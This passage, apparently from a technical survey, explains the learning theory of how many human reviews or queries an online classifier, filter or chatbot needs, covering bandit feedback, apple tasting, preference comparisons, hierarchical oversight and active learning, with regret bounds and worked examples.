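| 1 billion | 34.5 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 trillion | 34.5 billion | 830 million |

The difference is small at a million items, but it grows like $T^{1/4}$, so advance answers matter most to systems that make very many decisions. Although the items have to wait for the reviewer, the reviewer acts before any damage occurs, which matters even more when mistakes are irreversible.

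Russo and colleagues left open the case where the agent also sees the loss of its own action in every round, but not the losses of other actions. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) settled it. Earlier work on hints let the agent ask a weaker question, which of two actions will do better, but in every round. Russo and colleagues report that these hints keep regret constant however long the stream is, if the agent also sees all losses.

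### Scoring only the action taken

A chatbot that can send any of $K$ = 20 replies may receive a rating for the one it sent, which reveals nothing about the other 19. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, give the minimax regret for $m$ such scores as

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. If one answer grades all the actions, $\ln K$ takes the place of $K$. With 10,000 answers over a million rounds, and leaving out constants, the regret is about 44,700 for single scores and 17,300 for answers that grade all 20 replies. For a filter that can only pass or block, the two kinds of answer are equivalent, because a filter that hears its decision was wrong can infer the right one.

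Cheng and colleagues count each score as one observation, so a reviewer who grades all 20 replies to one message provides 20. By this count, 500 fully graded messages are worth about as much as 10,000 single scores. An operator gains from full grading only if it takes the reviewer less time than 20 separate ratings.

The lower bound in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) again compares two worlds, one in which every action succeeds half the time and another in which a single action succeeds with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. The agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ scores of that action to tell the worlds apart, and scores of other actions don't help. If it gets only $m$ scores across $K$ actions, some action gets at most $m/K$ of them. The agent can therefore miss an advantage of about $\sqrt{K/m}$ and lose $T\sqrt{K/m}$ over the whole stream.

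That paper is about problems in which the best action changes over time. If there are $J$ equally long periods, each with a different best action, the agent has only $m/J$ scores per period. When regret is measured against the best action in each period, the same calculation multiplies it by $\sqrt J$, so ten periods roughly triple it.

A chatbot normally reads the message before it picks a reply, so the comparison should be with policies instead of fixed replies. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) studies an agent that sees a cheap substitute signal in every round and has a budget of $m$ observations of the outcome that matters. Compared with the best of $N$ policies, its algorithm has a regret of about

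$$\sqrt{KT\ln N}\left(1+\sqrt{T/m}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. For 20 replies, 1,000 policies and 10,000 observations over a million rounds, this is about 129,000. When the agent observes every outcome, it falls to twice the usual $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$, or about 23,500. So for a fixed number of replies, a regret of order $\sqrt T$ takes scores in a constant share of all rounds, just as it does with correct answers given afterwards.

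Cheng and colleagues also consider agents that incur an extra loss of 1 whenever they change their action, for example because a platform has to reconfigure its systems. An agent that sees only scores of its own actions then has regret of at least order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, even if the overseer scores every round. For 20 actions and a million rounds this is about 27,100, and the agent can reach it with about 27,100 scores, so more scores don't improve the rate.

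Ofer Dekel and colleagues devised the hard streams for this result in 2013. In these streams, the losses of all actions rise and fall together at random. As long as the agent stays with one action, it can't separate this common movement from the quality of the action. It learns only by switching, and each switch adds a loss of 1. A switch therefore works like a query with a fixed loss, which explains why the rate is $T^{2/3}$ again.

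The overseer can overcome this limit by scoring actions the agent did not take. If the overseer gives these scores in addition to the usual ones, roughly the first 27,100 do not change the rate. After that, regret falls like $T\sqrt{K/m}$, where $m$ is the number of additional scores.

### Seeing the truth only for flagged items

A bank may investigate only the payments that its software flags as fraudulent. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because a person can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Each flag acts as a query, and there is no separate penalty for querying. The flag is correct if the payment is fraudulent and a mistake if it is innocent.

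If no policy is perfect, the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the rate of an easy game, up to a logarithmic factor. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that it lies between $\sqrt{dT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{dT\ln T}$ for a class with Littlestone dimension $d$. With $d = 9$ and a million payments, the bounds are about 1,060 and 33,500.

The investigators may still have a lot of work, however, because the software may have to flag a constant share of all payments to keep regret of order $\sqrt T$ on every stream. The two-policy lower bound for a fixed budget holds for any agent that sees at most $m$ answers, whether it gets them by asking or by flagging.

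If some policy is perfect, the number of mistakes is constant, of order $\sqrt T$ or linear in $T$, depending on the class. The $\sqrt T$ case arises, for example, when a bank knows that exactly one type of payment is fraudulent, but not which one. With full feedback, its software would make only one mistake, because it would pass everything until the first fraud went through and then flag that type. With feedback only on flagged payments, it would get no feedback on that fraud.

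Suppose there are 1,000 types with 1,000 payments each. The software can flag one payment of each type until it finds the fraudulent type, which takes about 500 false flags on average. Leaving some types untested risks missing 1,000 frauds, which raises the expected number of mistakes. With $\sqrt T$ types of $\sqrt T$ payments each, the same reasoning gives an expected number of mistakes of order $\sqrt T$ for any horizon $T$.

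The opposite case is far easier. If every type but one is fraudulent, the software can flag everything, and its first mistake reveals the exception. Both classes have Littlestone dimension 1, so that dimension doesn't explain the difference. Raman and colleagues introduce the effective width, $W$. They take the trees that define the Littlestone dimension and cut off each branch once it contains $w$ answers of "fraudulent". The effective width is the smallest $w$ for which the class's trees, cut this way, have bounded depth. The best possible number of mistakes is constant if $W = 1$, of order $\sqrt{(W-1)T}$ if $W$ is larger but finite, and linear in $T$ if $W$ is infinite, which happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. This kind of feedback can therefore slow learning, but any class that is learnable with full feedback remains learnable.

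Every finite class has an effective width of 1, so the number of mistakes can be bounded by a constant. The software can flag a payment whenever any remaining policy would. It then never misses a fraud, and each false flag eliminates at least one policy. With 1,000 policies, it makes at most 999 mistakes over any horizon.

On short streams, however, a strategy with $\sqrt T$ mistakes can be better. David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long, who introduced apple tasting in 2000, start with a learner designed for full feedback and make it flag each payment it would otherwise pass with probability $p$. These extra flags cause at most $pT$ mistakes, and a fraud that the learner would miss gets through about $1/p$ times before a random flag catches it. With the best choice of $p$, the total is at most $M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM_-}$, where $M_+$ and $M_-$ are the original learner's maximum numbers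 of false flags and misses. For the bank with one fraudulent type, this bound is 200 mistakes over 10,000 payments, compared with up to 999 for the simple strategy.

An agent with a backlog can also choose which item to handle first. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026), Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami model an agent that sees the full list of $T$ items at the start and picks the order. Their example is a company that has read all its job applications and decides one by one whom to interview.

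Letting the software choose the order of payments can make an impossible problem trivial. Suppose a payment is fraudulent when its risk score is above an unknown threshold. An adversary who chooses the order can force a number of mistakes that is linear in $T$, as with full feedback. If the software chooses, it can flag payments from the highest score down. The first innocent payment it flags shows that all the remaining ones are innocent, so it makes at most one mistake.

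When some policy is perfect, Devale and colleagues find four possible rates, which depend on the VC dimension, the star number and the self-directed dimension. The star number is the size of the largest set of items where one policy flags none of them and, for each item, another policy flags only that item. The self-directed dimension is the number of mistakes the agent would make with full feedback if it chose the order of the items.

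| Property of the policy class | Mistakes on $T$ items |
|---|---|
| Star number and self-directed dimension both finite | constant |
| Star number finite, self-directed dimension infinite | growing, but at most like $\log T$ |
| VC dimension finite, star number infinite | about $\sqrt T$ |
| VC dimension infinite | linear in $T$ |

The bank with one fraudulent type remains in the $\sqrt T$ class because it has to test the types one by one, whatever the order. If no policy is perfect, regret is about $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of the VC dimension, so thresholds again become learnable.

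### Showing one acceptable answer

Many questions put to a chatbot have more than one acceptable answer. If the overseer responds by writing a good reply, the chatbot doesn't learn whether its own, different reply was also good. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares kinds of feedback when no rule in the class is perfect. If the overseer shows only one acceptable answer in each round, regret can be linear in $T$ even for a class of three rules. If the overseer also says whether the chatbot's own reply was acceptable, regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the class and the number of possible answers. If the overseer lists all acceptable answers, regret is constant for some classes, including that class of three rules.

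Pour and colleagues count a rule as correct only if it predicts the exact set of acceptable answers, while the learner has to find just one of them. This benchmark is easier to match than the usual one, which helps explain how regret can stay constant. Still, a system that learns only from demonstrations can have linear regret. One extra bit per round, "acceptable" or "not acceptable", restores sublinear regret.

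### Comparing two outputs

People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to score one or write a better one. In the standard model, the agent sees a prompt, produces two outputs and may ask the overseer which is better. The overseer's answer is random, but the larger the better output's advantage, the more likely it is to be chosen. In the Bradley–Terry model, an output whose quality is higher by $r$ is chosen with probability $1/(1+e^{-r})$. Regret is the sum of how far both outputs fall short of the best one.

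If the agent asks in every round, comparisons are about as useful as scores. When an output's quality depends linearly on $d$ features of the prompt and the output, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) cites an algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) cites a matching lower bound that Aadirupa Saha proved in 2021.

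*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies how many of these comparisons an agent can skip. Its algorithm, AURORA, keeps a list of all preference models that are consistent with the answers so far. When a prompt arrives, AURORA finds every output that at least one of these models ranks best. If there is only one, AURORA uses it without asking. Otherwise it draws two of them and asks for a comparison. It draws them uniformly at first, then favours those that look better once its estimated regret reaches about $\sqrt T$.

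The bounds depend on two properties of the problem. The gap $\Delta$ is the smallest advantage that the best output has over any other on any prompt. The eluder dimension $d$ is the length of the longest series of comparisons in which no result follows approximately from the earlier ones. With a fixed number of possible outputs, and up to logarithmic factors, AURORA has

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \min\left(\sqrt T,\; \frac{d}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{queries} \;\lesssim\; \min\left(T,\; \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

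If the gap is fixed, the number of queries hardly grows with the horizon. For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, $d^2/\Delta^2$ equals 10,000. But the full bound also contains the cube of the number of outputs and the cube of a confidence parameter, which is at least several hundred over a million rounds. The bound therefore exceeds a million queries, or more than one per round, whatever the gap is. The theorem describes how the number of queries scales over very long horizons, but an operator can't use it to plan for a million rounds.

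Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of outputs and $T$ is the number of rounds, needs order $T$ comparisons on some instance. In that instance the gap is $\sqrt{K/T}$. With two outputs and a million rounds, the gap is 0.0014, and under their simplest preference model the better output wins only 50.07% of comparisons, so identifying it takes about as many comparisons as there are rounds.

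Another approach is to collect all the comparisons first. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) trains a neural network on actively chosen comparisons. After $m$ of them, the resulting policy falls short of the best output by at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$ on any prompt, where $d$ now measures the effective number of features. Over the following $T$ rounds, the total shortfall is at most about $T\sqrt{d/m}$, the usual rate for a fixed budget.

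The agent's choice of outputs to show the overseer can matter more than how often it asks. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) examine algorithms that fine-tune a language model on people's preferences while it is in use. One of these, VPO, favours outputs whose quality is uncertain relative to a reference and draws both outputs in each comparison from its current policy. In Li and Yan's example, three outputs have quality 1, 0 and 0. VPO may keep comparing the two bad outputs without reducing its uncertainty about how they compare with the good one.

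In this example, VPO has at least a 16% chance of falling short of the optimum by at least 1/2 in every round from the second to round $e^{r/\lambda}/2$. Here $r$ is the largest possible reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty for departing from the original model. With $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, a weight in the range that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model, the shortfall lasts for about $10^{21}$ rounds. Comparing each new output with one from the original model avoids this problem but creates another. If the original model is poor, the new output wins almost every time, so the agent learns little from the answers.

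Li and Yan instead compare an output from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the opponent improves along with the agent. For a fixed set of outputs and no prompts, they prove a regret of about $\sqrt T$ without the penalty. With the penalty, and under an assumption about how far the original model departs from human preferences, the exponent of $T$ is $(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)$, or 0.505 for $\lambda = 0.02$.

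In tasks with several steps, an agent that learns from comparisons can outperform its overseer. Sekhari and colleagues assume that the overseer prefers the action that would lead to a better result if the overseer took over afterwards. At each step the agent looks for the best action by this standard, which may differ from the one the overseer would have taken. An agent that imitates demonstrations has no such guarantee and may do no better than its overseer. The bounds for these tasks are those for single decisions, multiplied by the number of steps.

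### Judging only parts of an output

An overseer who can't judge an entire book or a large program may still be able to judge a chapter or a function. Yan and Lipton, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), study an agent that works on two levels. In their main example, a high-level policy chooses the arguments for an essay, and low-level policies write them out. If an essay has 10 arguments of 200 words each, the overseer can judge an outline of 10 points or a passage of 200 words, but not all 2,000 words together.

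If the overseer gives numerical scores, it only needs to score the passages. The value of an outline is the sum of its passages' scores, so the agent can work out which arguments are worth including. Yan and Lipton prove that the whole agent's regret is at most about the sum of the regrets on the separate writing tasks, so errors on different passages add up instead of multiplying. The agent's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ essays. The overseer has to score every passage the agent writes, which is 10 scores per essay in the example.

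The result also requires a large bonus for passages that make the argument they were supposed to make. Without it, the agent could learn to write passages that score well on their own but leave the essay with no sensible way to continue. Regret is measured against the best agent that divides essays in the same way, so low regret doesn't help much if the division is bad.

Even an unlimited number of comparisons between passages can be insufficient. Suppose the agent can use argument A or argument B, and the overseer only compares versions of A with each other and versions of B with each other. In one world, every version of A is worth 5 extra points, while in another, every version of B is. The extra points cancel in each comparison, so the overseer's answers follow the same pattern in both worlds. Whichever argument the agent settles on, it loses 5 points per essay in one of the worlds, as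 in a hopeless partial monitoring game. Scores avoid this problem because the overseer would give the better argument 5 more points.

The agent therefore also needs comparisons of outlines. Yan and Lipton consider two ways to ask for them:

- The overseer can judge each outline by how well the agent would currently write it. With $m$ comparisons of passages and $m$ of outlines, the final policy then falls short of the best one by about $m^{-1/2}$. The overseer has to know how good the agent is at each writing task, and keep this knowledge up to date as it improves.
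- The overseer can judge each outline as if the agent would write every passage perfectly. This is easier for the overseer, but the answers are biased because the real passages are not perfect. The guaranteed shortfall is only of order $m^{-1/4}$.

Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons of each kind give a shortfall of 0.01 if the overseer takes the agent's current ability into account, and 0.1 if the overseer imagines perfect writing. Reaching 0.01 in the second case takes 100 million comparisons of passages. These are upper bounds, so better algorithms might need fewer.

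The agent doesn't need comparisons of outlines if the passages already differ in every quality that distinguishes the outlines, because comparisons of passages then reveal how much each quality is worth. In that case the shortfall is about $m^{-1/2}$, and Yan and Lipton recommend not asking about outlines at all.

### Rates and query counts

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and treats the number of actions and the size of the policy class as fixed. Unless noted otherwise, the entries do not require any policy to be perfect. The entries for comparisons of parts together with outlines come from upper bounds and assume that the agent collects all its comparisons before it writes $T$ outputs.

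| Kind of answer | Regret with $m$ answers | Answers for $\sqrt T$ regret |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, after the agent acts | $T/\sqrt m$ | order $T$ |
| Best action in advance, nothing else visible | $\min(T/\sqrt m,\; T^2/m^2)$ | order $T^{3/4}$ |
| Best action in advance, all losses visible | $\min(\sqrt T,\; T/m)$ | none |
| Score of the action taken | $T/\sqrt m$ | order $T$ |
| Score of the action taken, with a loss for switching | $T/\sqrt m$, but never below $T^{2/3}$ | impossible |
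| Truth about flagged items, no perfect policy | $\sqrt T$ with unlimited flags | order $T$ flags |
| Truth about flagged items, one perfect policy | constant, $\sqrt T$ or $T$, depending on the class | at most order $\sqrt T$ false flags, unless the rate is $T$ |
| Comparison of two outputs | $T/\sqrt m$ | order $T$ in the worst case |
| Scores of parts | $\sqrt T$ if the overseer scores every part | order $T$ |
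| Comparisons of parts only | $T$ in the worst case | impossible in the worst case |
| Comparisons of parts and of outlines, at current ability | $T/\sqrt m$ | order $T$ |
| Comparisons of parts and of outlines, imagining perfect parts | $T/m^{1/4}$ | order $T^2$ |

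## When the data have structure that saves queries

The query counts so far are for the worst streams, where almost every item is close to a coin toss and answers about one kind of item don't help with the others. Real items are often more regular. If the correct decision depends only on whether a risk score exceeds some threshold, and items arrive at random, about 55 queries are enough for a million items. But if an adversary chooses the items, the same threshold problem can force regret linear in $T$, so an operator has to check such assumptions before relying on them.

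### Unrelated kinds of items

Suppose the items fall into $D$ equally common kinds, each with its own hidden bias $\varepsilon$ towards blocking or passing, like the languages in the fixed-budget lower bound for many policies. If the filter gets $n$ answers about one kind, its expected regret on the $T/D$ items of that kind is at least $\varepsilon (T/D)(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, by the two-world argument.

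The filter can divide its $m$ queries among the kinds as it likes. Because of the square root, an equal split of $m/D$ answers each minimizes the sum of these bounds, so the total regret is at least

$$\varepsilon T\left(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt{m/D}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = \tfrac14\sqrt{D/m}$ this equals $\tfrac18 T\sqrt{D/m}$. An average excess error of $\delta = R/T$ therefore requires

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{D}{64\,\delta^2}.$$

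There are $2^D$ possible lists of decisions, so $\ln N = D\ln 2$, and the sharper fixed-budget bound guarantees $\delta$ with about $0.35\,D/\delta^2$ queries. This is an upper bound on the number needed. With 100 kinds and a target of 1%, that number is between 15,600 and 347,000. If every item were its own kind, no answer would help with a later item.

A filter needs far fewer queries when the policy class is small. For example, a risk score with three decimals gives 1,000 kinds of items. To match the best possible list of decisions, one for each kind, with an excess error of 1%, a filter needs at least 156,000 queries. If it only has to match the best threshold, about 1,000 policies remain and 34,500 queries are enough. However, the best threshold may make many more errors than the best list.

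For infinite classes, the lower bound holds with the VC dimension $d$ in place of $D$, because a class with VC dimension $d$ can label some set of $d$ items in every possible way. Sauer's lemma limits such a class to roughly $T^d$ labellings of $T$ items, so $d\ln T$ can replace $\ln N$ in the upper bound, up to constants, when items arrive at random.

### Labels that are rarely close to a coin toss

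A small class reduces $D$ but leaves the factor $1/\delta^2$, which comes from items whose correct decision is almost random. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an item with features $x$ should be blocked. Under bounded noise, also called the Massart condition, $p(x)$ differs from 1/2 by at least a fixed $\gamma > 0$ for every item.

With the two policies "block everything" and "pass everything", the effect is easy to calculate. The majority of $m$ answers is misleading with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma^2m}$, and following the wrong policy loses $2\gamma T$. To keep expected regret below $R$, the filter therefore needs about

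$$m = \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2\gamma T}{R}$$

answers. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and a regret of 10, this is 495 answers for a million items and 841 for a billion. At $\gamma = 0.01$, a million items take 38,000.

Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, extend this to general policy classes. They assume that items arrive at random and that the class contains the best possible rule. Their agent either queries an item or decides it alone, and only the items it decides alone count towards regret. The agent keeps a list of plausible policies and queries an item only when those policies disagree about it. After every $M$ answers, it removes the policies that did clearly worse than the best one.

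For thresholds, the plausible policies form an interval, and the agent asks only about scores inside it. If each batch of $M$ answers halves the interval, fewer than one item in a million falls inside it after 20 batches. The agent therefore makes about $M\log_2 T$ queries. To keep expected regret below 1/2 over the whole stream, it must almost never discard the best policy, which requires $M$ to grow like $d\ln T$, so the total is of order $d\log^2T$.

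A second version of the algorithm allows a constant probability of discarding the best policy in any batch. Before each round of eliminations, it uses new answers to check whether the best policy is probably still on the list, and returns to an earlier list if not. This reduces the number of queries to order $d\log T$, but regret is no longer bounded by a constant.

Order $\log T$ answers are also necessary in this regime when regret has to be smaller than $T$ by a factor of some power of $T$, for instance of order $\sqrt T$. Huang and colleagues state the lower bound for any sublinear regret, which is too broad. By the formula for two policies, order $\ln\ln T$ answers are enough if regret may be as large as $T/\ln T$.

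The constants make these theorems useless for a stream of ordinary size. For thresholds with evenly spread scores, when $\gamma = 0.25$ and the stream has a million items, the first algorithm's guarantee requires batches of more than 71,000 answers, and the second's requires batches of more than 16,000.

Bounded noise also rules out a common case, in which $p(x)$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the risk score increases and so passes through 1/2. The Tsybakov condition covers this by limiting how many items lie near 1/2. The share with $|p(x)-1/2|\le\gamma$ may be at most a constant times $\gamma^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. A steady rise corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$, and bounded noise to $\alpha = 1$. For constant regret, Huang and colleagues prove that the necessary number of queries is

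$$T^{(2-2\alpha)/(2-\alpha)}$$

up to logarithmic factors and the VC dimension. This is $T^{2/3}$ for a steady rise. If regret may grow like $\sqrt T$, their lower bound for the same case falls to order $\sqrt T$ queries, compared with order $T$ for worst-case streams.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) avoids noise conditions by letting the agent abstain on uncertain items at a loss slightly below that of a coin toss. Items near 1/2 then do little harm, and the number of labels needed for learning grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks. However, someone still has to handle the items on which the agent abstains. If they go to the same reviewers, the total human workload may not fall.

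### One policy clearly better than the rest

The filter can also save queries if one policy is consistently better than the rest. Castro and colleagues assume that in every round, whatever has happened before, the best policy's expected loss is at least $\Delta$ lower than any other policy's.

The algorithm is designed to query as rarely as possible without weakening the regret guarantee it would have if it saw every answer. The rule is simplest when one policy is perfect. Let $a$ be the share of the remaining policies that disagree with the majority about whether to block. The filter follows the majority and queries with probability $1/\log_2(1/a)$. It queries every time if the policies split evenly, half the time if a quarter dissent, and about 10% of the time if one in 1,000 dissents. The expected number of mistakes is still at most $\log_2 N$, as with full feedback.

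Without a perfect policy, the filter uses exponential weights, and $A$ becomes the weighted share. The query probability is now

$$q = \min\left(4A(1-A)+\frac{\eta}{3},\; 1\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is 100% for an even split but only about 4% when policies with 99% of the weight agree. The filter's regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ on every stream, or about 1,860 with 1,000 policies and a million items. On streams with a gap $\Delta$, it asks at most

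$$\frac{50}{\eta\Delta^2}\ln\frac{N\ln T}{\eta} + 3\eta T + 1$$

times on average. Since the best learning rate is of order $1/\sqrt T$, this is about $\sqrt T/\Delta^2$, up to logarithms.

For $\Delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 policies, the bound is 9.7 million queries for a million items, so it guarantees no saving. The bound falls to 39% of the stream for a billion items and 1.5% for a trillion. Castro and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound. If arrivals were guaranteed to be random and the gap fixed, a filter would need only order $\log T/\Delta^2$ queries, so much of the $\sqrt T$ may come from requiring the filter to stay safe on other streams.

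Similar policies also make $\Delta$ tiny. Thresholds of 0.700 and 0.701 differ on about one item in 1,000, so the gap is at most 0.001 and $1/\Delta^2$ is at least a million. In practice the algorithm can save queries even then. Castro and colleagues simulated 50,000 items with 225 thresholds, and in one of their two set-ups the gap was about 0.00001. The number of queries still grew more slowly than the number of items, and regret was only slightly higher than with full feedback. Neighbouring thresholds give the same result on most items, so the query probability is usually low even while the best threshold is uncertain.

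### Losses that vary little over time

Data can also be regular in that a policy's loss is nearly the same in every round. Exponential weights can't exploit this, because the algorithm divides each observed loss by the query probability $q$. At $q = 0.01$, a steady loss of 0.3 is estimated as 30 in the rounds with a query, about one in 100, and as zero in the rest.

Mitra and Gopalan's algorithms avoid this noise by keeping an estimate $\mu$ of each policy's average loss. They set the estimated loss to $\mu + (\ell-\mu)/q$ when the filter queries and to $\mu$ otherwise. This divides only the deviation from $\mu$ by $q$, so steady losses produce little noise.

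As with revealing actions, the regret bound for a fixed budget depends on $Q^*$, the quadratic variation of the best policy's loss. It is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q^*\,T\ln N}{m}}.$$

If the best policy is wrong on 5% of items, achieving the same regret takes about a fifth as many queries as when $Q^*$ is at its maximum. But the theorem applies only when $mQ^*/T$ is at least $1458\,N^2\ln(NT)$. With 1,000 policies, this rules out streams of fewer than 100 billion items.

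A second bound, $\sqrt{2QT\ln N/m}$, holds for any budget, where $Q$ is the sum of the quadratic variations of all policies. It improves on the general bound only if $Q$ is below $T/4$, which is rarely true when losses are either 0 or 1. For example, six policies that each err on 5% of a million items have $Q$ = 285,000, above the threshold of 250,000. The bound is more useful for graded losses. Suppose ten chatbot policies receive scores between 0 and 1, and each policy's score fluctuates by about 0.01 around its own average. Then $Q$ is about 1,000 over a million rounds, and 1,000 queries guarantee a regret of at most about 2,150, compared with 33,900 under the general bound.

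Mitra and Gopalan's lower bound depends on $Q$, $T$ and $m$ in the same way but is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, which is about 32 for 1,000 policies. They do not give a lower bound in terms of $Q^*$.

### Items that resemble labelled ones

Noise, gaps and variation are properties of the losses. The features of the items can also save queries, if similar items have the same correct decision. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) studies a system that answers users' questions and can pass any of them to a human expert. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers representing its meaning. There are $K$ possible answers, and the questions with a given answer occupy a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

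The conservative hull-based classifier stores the questions that the expert has answered and groups them by answer. Each group has a convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. If a new question falls inside a hull, the classifier gives that group's answer. Otherwise, it asks the expert. Since the true region for each answer is convex, each hull lies within the right region and the classifier never answers wrongly. It doesn't need to construct the hulls, because a linear program can check whether a point is inside one.

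With $d = 1$, the regions are intervals. After $n$ random questions in an interval, the next one falls outside their hull with probability $2/(n+1)$. A region that receives a share $s$ of all questions contains about $st$ of them by round $t$, so the probability that the next question falls in this region but outside its hull is about $s\cdot 2/(st) = 2/t$, whatever $s$ is. Summing over $K$ regions and $T$ rounds gives at most $2K\ln(T+1)$ queries. For a filter with two decisions and a million items, this is the 55 mentioned above. About half of these queries concern very low or very high scores, and a filter designed for a threshold rule could skip them.

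Réveillard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the rate $K\log T$ for $d = 1$, even if it is allowed to guess. However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With two regions and a million items, the lower bound is only 0.14 queries.

In higher dimensions, random points leave the corners of a region uncovered for a long time, and the number of queries grows like $\log^dT$. The constant factor depends on the shapes of the regions. If a straight line cuts a square into two four-sided regions and items are evenly spread, the leading term is $2.7\ln^2T$, or about 510 queries for a million items. For the same million items, $\ln^dT$ without constants exceeds a million at $d = 6$, and the hulls don't cover much of the space until the number of samples is exponential in $d$.

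These results require items to arrive at random. An adversary can make thresholds unlearnable by always placing the next item in the middle of the remaining interval, and the same strategy defeats this system. In every round, the system must either query, which adds to its regret, or guess with a 50% chance of error, so its regret is linear in $T$. If the boundary is random, the adversary doesn't have to react to the system's decisions.

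### Experiments with the hull rule

For high-dimensional embeddings, Réveillard and colleagues add a version of their rule that guesses more readily. It answers when the question's distance to the nearest hull is at most $\tau$ times its distance to every other hull. At $\tau = 0$ this is the original rule, and at $\tau = 1$ the system never asks once it has seen every possible answer. They have no regret bound for values in between, because the stored questions are no longer a random sample.

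The experiments assign a reward of 1 to a correct guess, −1 to a query and −10 to a wrong guess. Compared with a correct guess, a query therefore adds 2 to the regret and a wrong guess adds 11. The next table shows regret on 5,000 artificial items, where querying every item would give a regret of 10,000. For the tunable version, the table uses the best value of $\tau$ in each case.

| Dimension | Hull rule, evenly spread items | Tunable rule, evenly spread items | Hull rule, clustered items | Tunable rule, clustered items |
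|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 110 | 130 | 106 |
| 4 | 2,972 | 1,593 | 2,337 | 573 |
| 10 | 9,489 | 5,233 | 8,821 | 23 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9,559 | 10,000 | 23 |

In 50 dimensions, the hull rule queries nearly every item. The tunable rule saves almost no queries when the items are evenly spread, but it needs hardly any when they form separate clusters.

The main test on real data used 7,365 Quora questions, sorted into 1,103 groups that each share an answer. The system started with one labelled question from every group and then handled the other 6,262. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers from the Mistral E5 model, the tunable rule had a regret of 836 at $\tau = 0.9$. Asking about every question would have lost 12,524, and never asking lost 4,048. That regret corresponds to at most 418 queries or 76 wrong answers, so the expert saw no more than 7% of the questions, excluding the 1,103 labelled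 at the start.

The result also depended heavily on $\tau$, which the researchers chose after seeing the outcomes. Regret was 2,705 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 1,204 at $\tau = 0.95$. Measuring the distance to the nearest stored question rather than to the hull made little difference. The savings on real data therefore probably came from similar questions clustering together, not from the convexity the theorem assumes.

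Smaller groups made the task harder. On ComQA, with about 2.3 questions per group, the lowest regret was 1,870. On a collection from technical forums, with 1.34 questions per group, the best $\tau$ fell to 0.3. Average regret per question there was about one half after 3,000 questions and one third after 24,000.

### When to stop asking near the boundary

Many systems query the items closest to their decision boundary, where their predictions are least certain. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) calculates when this is a good idea for a linear classifier that is updated after each answer. The items follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the expert's labels contain no noise.

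If every mistake during learning counts and each query adds $c$ to the loss, the best schedules found query the items nearest the decision boundary. The classifier queries only within a distance of the boundary that shrinks roughly like $1/t$. If it queries only when doing so lowers its immediate loss, mistakes and queries both grow like $\log t$. But this rule queries too little when $c$ is large, and it never queries when $c$ is above $1/2$, since even an untrained classifier is right half the time. A schedule optimized for the whole horizon queries more at the beginning and has a lower total loss.

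If only the final accuracy matters and the number of queries is fixed, however, the best schedules skip the nearest items as well as the farthest ones. In this learning rule, the size of a correction is proportional to the item's distance from the boundary, so an answer about a very close item changes almost nothing. The classifier rarely gets distant items wrong, so answers about them also add little. Querying items at intermediate distances helped most when few queries were allowed. An operator who trains a filter offline should therefore query different items than an operator whose filter is already making decisions.

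Cui and colleagues also tested a threshold of $K/t$, where $K$ is an adjustable constant, on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. With a query penalty of 0.2, it compared well with older query rules, though the team tuned every rule's constants in hindsight.

Neural networks are a further exception, even when every mistake counts. The short-sighted rule should query whenever the probability of a mistake is at least $c$. In a linear classifier, this probability depends only on the distance from the boundary, but in a network with a hidden layer, two items with the same output can have different chances of error. Cui and colleagues give an example with two hidden neurons in which the items worth querying barely overlap with those whose output is close to the threshold. Their formula for identifying the items worth querying uses the true boundary, which a real system would have to estimate.

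### Checking the structure and limiting the damage

The most direct check is a random audit of items that the filter would decide without asking. If the reviewer finds no errors among $n$ audited items, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Supporting an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 audited items with no errors, and supporting one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

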